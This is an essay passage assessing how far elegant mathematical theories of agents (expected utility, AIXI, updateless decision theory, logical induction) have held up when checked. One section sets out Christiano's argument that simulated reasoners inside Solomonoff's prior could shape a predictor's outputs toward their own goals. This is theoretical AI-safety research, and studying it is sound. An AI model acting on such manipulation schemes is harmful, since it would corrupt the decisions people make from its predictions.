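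An anonymous critic replied that people and AI models that behave somewhat like agents already exist, and that a theory that applies to neither would give little reason for confidence about more powerful agents. The critic also pointed out that how far people and AI models behave like agents is a factual question that thought alone cannot settle.

Altair answered that he had ruled out experiments for his present work, but not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one. He can fairly say that he has nothing to test yet, but researchers also choose their definitions at this stage, so taste has the most influence when there is the least to correct it.

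Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, since both study extremes that nobody can observe. Altair called this a misunderstanding, because he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. Showell replied that he would like to see such a theory.

Cole Wyeth gave the example of his prediction that language models would, without extra training, do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's prior. Apparently they do. This shows that ideas from the field can lead to experiments, but it is weak evidence that Solomonoff's prior is the right ideal. A model that has learned to continue many kinds of text might do well on such sequences even if a different ideal were right. Wyeth called the connection very loose.

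The critic complained more broadly that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that did not. A commenter, aysja, responded by listing ideas that came largely from thought, including Turing machines, information theory, Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. Aysja added that most experiments also fail, and that a few great successes can make up for many failures.

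As with general relativity, that last point is a reason to let some people work this way, but not a reason to believe their theories before they are tested. Some of the examples also relied on data. Schrödinger, for instance, used measurements of how often X-rays cause mutations. To learn from these successes, we have to examine what made them possible and whether agent theory shares those conditions.

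### The analogy with computation

*Agent foundations* relies most on the example of computer science. Altair argues that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before electronic computers, could have worked out the theory of computation if they had needed it badly enough. He describes Alan Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement follows from a set of axioms, and that his work on real machines came later. The correction makes Turing machines an example of what the critic described, mathematics that people remember because it later became useful.

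The critic suspected that computation might be "sort of a one-off", an everyday idea that happened to have a neat formal theory. Consciousness, for example, has no such theory so far. Probability and information do, so computation is not unique, but nobody has counted how many attempts to formalize everyday ideas have failed.

Turing's definition had support beyond its elegance. Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel had described computation in ways that looked quite different, and mathematicians proved that the same functions are computable under all three definitions. Turing had also started from something familiar, a person calculating with pencil and paper. The definition would fail if anyone found a procedure that a person could carry out mechanically but a Turing machine could not, and nobody has found one in ninety years.

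Agent theory has a little of this agreement. Several sets of axioms imply that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But many of these sets share debatable assumptions, such as that an agent can compare any two options, and rival theories of rational choice still recommend different actions in the same puzzle. Comparing the theory with people is also less decisive, because a theorist can call people irrational when their choices violate the axioms, whereas Turing could not have dismissed a clerk's correct calculation.

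Information theory suggests what better evidence would look like. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the average number of bits needed to record each toss of a coin cannot be less than

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of heads. A fair coin needs one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time needs only 0.47, so a good code can store a thousand tosses in about 470 bits. Engineers already wanted to compress messages, and they could build codes to see how close they came to the limit. A comparable result about agents would say how well any agent with given resources can do at a task that people already care about, and real agents would come close to that limit. Kosoy's programme aims at guarantees of roughly this kind. Such a result would be better evidence for a definition of rationality than its elegance.

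### The analogy with physics

One participant in the 2018 debate imagined two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that the planets move by a simple rule, probably in circles, and the other says that nature is too complicated for rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the correct rule. Ngo replied that expecting a simple rule would not help people who study happiness or try to predict which new companies will succeed. Those people make progress by trying things, and elegant equations might only distract them.

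Even in astronomy, Tycho Brahe's measurements forced Kepler to give up circular orbits. The solar system was also unusually easy to start with. The Sun has more than 99% of its mass, so each planet moves almost as if the others were not there. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* similarly says that science began with systems that were simple by nature, such as the planets, or that people had made simple, such as surfaces with little friction. What scientists learned from these systems helped them with harder cases.

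Physicists can start with an idealized case, such as a frictionless surface, and add the complications back one at a time. The closest equivalent in agent theory may be a game with fixed rules, where theorists can work out ideal play exactly and observe how people and programs play. But the rules of a game specify the options and what counts as winning. Agents in the world have to work these out for themselves, and this is much of what the theory is supposed to explain. It is therefore less clear than in physics that adding the complications back would lead to an account of real agents.

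Einstein also started his thought experiments from well-tested principles, and he could check his results against Mercury's orbit. Agent theorists can similarly start from logic and probability, but these don't determine what an agent should believe before it has any evidence, or what it should want.

Altair also cites cosmologists, who worked out the history of the universe without being able to experiment on it, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions and explosions mostly right. Cosmologists could still make observations, which led them to reject the steady-state theory. Enrico Fermi's team measured how neutrons behaved in a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite before it started the first reactor in 1942. Physicists could go badly wrong where they lacked a measurement. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because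 its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. These cases show that people can succeed without first testing the finished thing, but those who did had already tested many of its parts.

### Other sciences as a guide

Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to Altair's approach, suggested that agents might belong with complex systems, such as ecosystems and economies. Researchers in that field prove some general results but also have to rely on observation and simulation. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as its weight to the power of three quarters, so an animal 16 times heavier uses only about 8 times as much energy. The law and its explanation are both elegant, but biologists found the law through measurements decades before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the way branching networks carry supplies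 through a body. Bagiński considered it an open question what form a theory of agents will take. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to Altair from November 2025, likewise found no settled view of what kind of field it is.

In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he now held something very close to the realism he had once criticised, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free", meaning that they apply to groups as well as individuals, so evidence from economics and politics can improve theories of AI agents, and vice versa.

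A change of mind is not evidence by itself, but this version of realism has an advantage over the one Ngo described in 2018, because researchers have plenty of agents to observe if the same principles govern a person, a company and a country. One sceptic of scale-free theories has guessed, for instance, that an agent plans about as far ahead as it can expect to survive its competitors, so a company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. Economists could test this by comparing how far ahead firms plan in industries where bankruptcy is common and where it is rare. The sceptic thinks such rules would still not explain how millions of people manage to build a country and send rockets to the Moon.

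## How elegant theories of agents have fared when checked

Researchers have proposed several short, exact theories of how a rational agent should think and choose, and have found ways to check them. Expected utility theory has been checked the longest, because anyone can compare it with the choices people make.

### Expected utility and the Allais choices

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived a rule for choosing between gambles from a few axioms. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses a slightly later version with three:

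- A person can compare any two gambles, and her preferences do not run in circles.
- A small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse a clear preference.
- If she prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third gamble in the same proportions does not change that preference.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she gave each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and picked the gamble with the largest value of

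Σ p(x) u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the outcome. It is easy to see the appeal of getting one rule for every risky choice from three short conditions. Economists call the last condition independence, and *On The Independence Axiom* explains that it does most of the work. Without it, a person can still rank all gambles consistently, but she need not maximise expected utility.

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to challenge the theory. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the theory, later presented them as a lottery with 100 tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs.

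| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. Many choose D over C because D offers a far larger prize for only slightly more risk. But A and B give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, and on the other eleven tickets A is the same as C and B is the same as D. By independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

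The algebra gives the same result. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Choosing A means that u(100) is greater than 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), so 0.11 u(100) is greater than 0.10 u(500). Choosing D means that 0.11 u(100) is less than 0.10 u(500), so no set of utilities fits both choices.

Experimenters have tested the Allais paradox on thousands of people. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko re-analysed 81 of these experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and called the paradox "fragile". Four of the experiments show how much the results depend on experimental details.

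| Set-up | Choices fit the theory | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary prizes of up to $8.8 million | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| The same prizes, with the gambles described in steps | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Real prizes of up to $28 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Real prizes of up to $23, with different probabilities | 41% | 3% | 56% |

In Allais's version, choosing B over A moves 11% of the probability away from the middle prize, nearly all of it to the top prize. In the last experiment, about half of the probability moved went to the top prize and half to winning nothing, and most people broke the rule in the opposite direction.

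Blavatskyy and colleagues say that a theory that explains the choices of nine people in ten is very successful. That is a fair comment on the third experiment but not on the fourth. Expected utility describes some human choices well and others badly, and nobody could have worked out from the axioms which choices it would describe well.

### A standard for choosing well

Savage himself first preferred A and D. After thinking about the tickets, he switched from D to C and wrote, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Many defenders of expected utility likewise treat it as a standard for choosing well, not a description of what people do. Allais was attacking that standard. Mongin shows that Allais's argument concerned "the rational man", not "the real man", and that Allais thought a very prudent person could sensibly choose A and D.

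It is legitimate in principle to defend the theory by treating choices that violate its axioms as errors, since people's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. But arithmetic can be checked in other ways, such as by counting out apples to confirm that 7 + 5 is 12. If choices that fit the axioms count as evidence for the theory and all other choices count as errors, no choice can count against it.

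Some economists have asked people whether they regard their own violations of axioms as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained six axioms, including independence, to people and offered to use each one to make choices for them. People accepted about 85% of the time. Many then broke the same axioms in their own choices. When the experimenters pointed this out, people changed their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

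*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) weakens this apparent support for Savage by analysing the same data one axiom at a time. It compares each axiom with a deliberately silly rule that reversed it. For only two axioms were people clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the real axiom than to fit the reversed rule, and independence was not one of them. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find violations of independence too hard to recognise, even when someone points them out.

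Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the silly rules, which might make any real axiom look good by comparison. They found that about 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional. They tested a close relative of independence rather than the axiom itself, and chose gambles in which a person might violate axioms to avoid regret. So there is little evidence so far that most people who violate independence see their choice as a mistake. Even if they did, this would show only that they found the axiom attractive.

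Another defence is that people who violate the axioms can lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman who prefers A and D holds option C. She pays a small fee to swap it for D. The organiser then announces whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she has a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million, but she would rather have 100 million for certain, so she pays again to swap back. She then holds C again and has paid two fees. If the ticket is not among the first eleven, she gets nothing, as she would have with C, but has paid the first fee.

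This argument is better than an appeal to intuition because the loss does not depend on anyone's taste. But she could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to keep D and sticking to that plan, though whether a rational person may do so is disputed.

### Whether economists mistook beauty for truth

After the financial crisis, the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* (2009) that economists as a group "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". One of his examples is the capital asset pricing model, which finance theorists built by assuming that every investor rationally balances risk against reward. He calls the model wonderfully elegant, but thinks the appeal of such models led economists to ignore how markets can collapse.

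Krugman admits that finance theorists also had a lot of statistical evidence, but he complains that they mostly compared asset prices with each other and seldom asked whether prices made sense given what companies earned. He repeats a joke about economists who find that a two-quart bottle of ketchup costs twice as much as a one-quart bottle and conclude that the ketchup market is perfectly efficient.

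John Cochrane, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied to Krugman within days. In *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (Cochrane, 2009), he says that what Krugman calls beauty is logical consistency and plausible assumptions about behaviour, and that both are preconditions for truth. He thinks economics needs more mathematics, because without it people lose track of what follows from what. He also points out that if markets are efficient, nobody can predict a crash, so economists' failure to predict one does not refute the theory.

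Cochrane is right about the crash and about consistency, but a consistent theory can still be false, and the two men disagree about which assumptions are plausible. He gives a better defence of elegant models when he discusses a theorem that government borrowing has the same effect as taxation. He says its assumptions are obviously untrue, but that it is useful because economists must then say which assumption fails and what difference that makes. An elegant theory used this way is a starting point for research, and nobody has to believe it.

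Cochrane's account of share prices shows how hard it can be to test a theory of agents. Prices move more than sensible forecasts of future profits would justify. This could be because investors are irrational, or because their willingness to take risks changes. Cochrane says both explanations fit the same observations unless someone specifies how much moods or attitudes to risk can vary, and that no theory does this well.

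### AIXI

Expected utility theory leaves open where the probabilities come from. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter filled this gap with Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. The resulting agent, AIXI, acts in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Hutter's equation for its action at step k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

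The brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that would output the observations and rewards up to step m if run on a universal machine U with the agent's actions as input. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q). In words, AIXI considers every computable world that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it also acts optimally later.

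The equation defines a single agent for all computable environments without including details of any particular one. Hutter also proved that AIXI is optimal in certain senses. But U has to be a particular machine, and the equation does not specify which. Choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language.

The choice of machine matters less and less for prediction as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this is not true for AIXI. They start with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They then describe a "hell" world that matches the ordinary mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. A suitable choice of machine gives this world about 99% of the weight.

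Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, doing nothing earns 0.02 on average, and exploring would really earn 0.9. The agent gives the ordinary worlds only 1% of the weight, so it values exploring at about 0.009 and stays idle. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the two kinds of world look identical while it does nothing.

The same trick can make AIXI predict only one binary digit in three correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. The bad machine can still be similar to a good one. In this example, it needs only seven extra bits to run any of the good machine's programs.

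Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the same kind of prior. By that measure, AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible if it and the test use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent could, and there is a machine for which doing nothing is almost the best possible behaviour. Leike and Hutter proved that for every agent, including AIXI, no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

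*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to further classes of environment. Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The most serious attempt ranked machines by how easily they can simulate each other, and that calculation has no solution.

AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Researchers can also add a rule that makes it explore, and its average performance then approaches the best possible with any choice of machine. But the agent then has to try actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. The equation looks complete because a single letter stands for that choice.

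### Reasoners inside the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a stranger problem with Solomonoff's prior in 2016. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using the prior to make important decisions, they could make their universe's output match that person's data so far, then continue it in whatever way served their own goals.

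A program without manipulators has to describe our physics and specify where in our universe the data come from, which may take many bits. Christiano argued that the manipulators' program could be shorter, because they would pick out the data that important decisions depend on. If it were ten bits shorter, it would have about a thousand times the weight, and more data would not change that ratio as long as both programs fitted it.

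One reply is that the manipulators have to predict correctly until they act, and a program that makes one definite false prediction is permanently ruled out. This limits the number of errors they can cause, though one error at the right moment might be enough. Another reply is that the prior is uncomputable, so the manipulators cannot calculate it. They would have to guess which predictors exist and which programming languages those predictors use, and divide their efforts between the possibilities. Someone building a real predictor could also penalise programs that take a long time to run, as one simulating a universe would.

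Nobody can calculate the weights, so neither side has proved its case. But the argument does show that a short program can have very complicated contents, so program length is a doubtful measure of how simple or harmless a hypothesis is.

### Inferring what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine goes badly wrong if it tries to learn a person's goals by looking for the simplest combination of a goal and a way of choosing that explains the person's behaviour.

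If Tom takes an apple from the office kitchen when he is rested and a chocolate bar when he is tired, at least five explanations fit his choices.

| What Tom wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Always the apple | Takes what he wants when rested, and the opposite when tired |
| Always the chocolate | Takes the opposite of what he wants when rested, and what he wants when tired |
| The apple when rested, the chocolate when tired | Always takes what he wants |
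| The chocolate when rested, the apple when tired | Always takes the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

Most people would choose the first explanation, that Tom wants to eat well but gives in when he is tired. A machine trying to help Tom would hide the chocolate if it accepted that explanation, hide the apples if it accepted the second, and leave both on the counter if it accepted the third. Watching Tom for longer would not show which explanation is right, because all five predict exactly the same behaviour.

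Simplicity does not help either. A program can run the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour to find out what the person does in every situation. A few more lines of code then turn that behaviour into any of the last three explanations, so these are always close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing takes only a few symbols, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first, although it gets Tom's wishes exactly backwards.

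Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that the sensible explanation of a real person is much longer than the absurd ones, but they give good reasons to think so. The sensible explanation has to include how strongly tiredness, habit and the wording of a question affect each decision, and a record of the person's actions does not determine this. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, as Solomonoff's prior does.

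Researchers can infer preferences if they assume, for example, that people usually choose well and make random errors, and such models fit some human data. But an assumption of this kind has to come from outside the data. Similarly, we can't tell from a person's choices in Allais's problems alone whether they made a mistake or simply value certainty.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Its rule is to follow the policy that looks best from the point of view you had before you observed anything. A policy π says what to do after each possible observation, and the rule chooses the π that maximises

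Σ P(w) U(w, π)

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is each world's original probability, and U(w, π) is how good the result is in that world. It is expected utility applied to whole policies, and the probabilities never change.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* applies the rule to a problem called Counterfactual Mugging. In the usual version, a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, so an agent that updates on the result keeps the money. But the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

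The same rule handles cases that had looked like separate puzzles. *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's review of a closely related theory, describes some of them. In one, Stormy can threaten to reveal Donald's secret, although carrying out the threat would hurt her too. She has a reason to threaten him if he is sure to pay, but not if she knows he will refuse. On the standard view, Donald would be better off if Stormy thought him irrational, whereas the updateless view holds that refusing is the rational policy.

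Critics can reply that once the threat has been made, refusing only makes Donald worse off, and that a reputation for refusing can be useful even if refusing is not a good choice. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to single actions or to policies. More such examples are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because each side can explain them all.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* presents one idea from the theory as a simple lesson that newcomers can learn separately from the rest. Dai came to think the rest was the hard part. In 2023 he wrote that his theory had made decision theory look more puzzling than ever, and listed problems that, as far as he knew, nobody had solved.

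One problem concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a population of strangers is 90% updateless agents who reason alike and 10% agents who always defect, the updateless agents do best to cooperate. They then average 2.7 points, compared with 1 if they all defected, but the defectors average 4.6. It is unclear what an agent should conclude when a different kind of agent does better.

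Dai's formula also assumes that agents have no self-centred values, but people care especially about themselves. A woman who expects a machine to copy her may want both copies to do well, but afterwards each may put itself first.

The theory also requires an agent to work out what would follow if it chose differently. If the agent is a program, its code already determines its choice, so supposing a different choice is like supposing that 7 is even. Dai did not know how to define such suppositions, or whether any definition would lead to sensible decisions. The short formula hides this problem because it is written as if U(w, π) had a value for every policy.

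### Logical induction

The strongest case for elegance in agent theory is logical induction, MIRI's method for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price in dollars is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. The only requirement is, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can run reasonably fast makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

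About one digit of pi in ten seems to be a 7. If the market kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 15 cents, for digits too far along to calculate quickly, a trader could sell a share in each one. She would collect 15 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. The requirement rules out such unlimited profit, so the price has to approach 10 cents unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

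Similar arguments show that a reasoner that meets the requirement has many other properties, such as recognising patterns in mathematics before it can prove them, learning from observations if it has enough time, and coming to trust its own later judgments. Researchers had wanted several of these properties before they had a method that provided them. Producing these properties is much better evidence for a definition than being short, because a poorly chosen definition would probably have missed some.

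The theory is still not evidence that good reasoning in practice works this way. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so a reasoner that meets the requirement could have absurd beliefs for a billion steps first. It also covers only what to believe. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the method, describes the method as a first step towards models of rational behaviour. Dai's problem of working out what would follow from a different choice was still on his list seven years later.

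### Checks that agent theorists can use

Agent theorists have at least five kinds of check, and each can miss an elegant mistake.

| Check | What it can reveal | How a mistake can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The theory lacks a property people hoped for | A bad definition can have valid theorems |
| Impossibility result or counterexample | No agent can meet all the demands, or an absurd agent meets them | Defenders can call the example unnatural |
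| Test problem | The theory recommends something nearly everyone rejects | People disagree about the right answer |
| Human choices | People do not choose this way, even after reflection | Defenders can call the people irrational |
| Current AI systems | Trained agents do not behave as predicted | Later systems may be different |

Impossibility results and counterexamples are the most likely to expose a mistake in an elegant theory. One is enough, and anyone can verify it, whether or not they like the theory. They work best on a theory that makes definite claims. Leike and Hutter could refute claims about AIXI because Hutter had defined "optimal" precisely.

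A theory's success on a test problem is weaker evidence for it if the theorist already had the problem in mind. Updateless decision theory handles Counterfactual Mugging, but both came out of the same discussion. A theory deserves more credit for a sensible answer to a problem that someone else invented later, as a scientific theory does for predicting new data.

Human choices and the behavior of AI systems can count against a theory only if its supporters say beforehand what they expect. Philosophers have long argued about how a person should play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Researchers can't set up that game with humans, but they can easily set it up with two copies of the same AI model and repeat it with different payoffs and wording. The model's training data may include the philosophers' arguments, so researchers would also need versions of the game that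 look nothing like the published ones. The results would show which theory best describes the model's behavior and what payoff each strategy earns, but not which theory a rational agent ought to follow.
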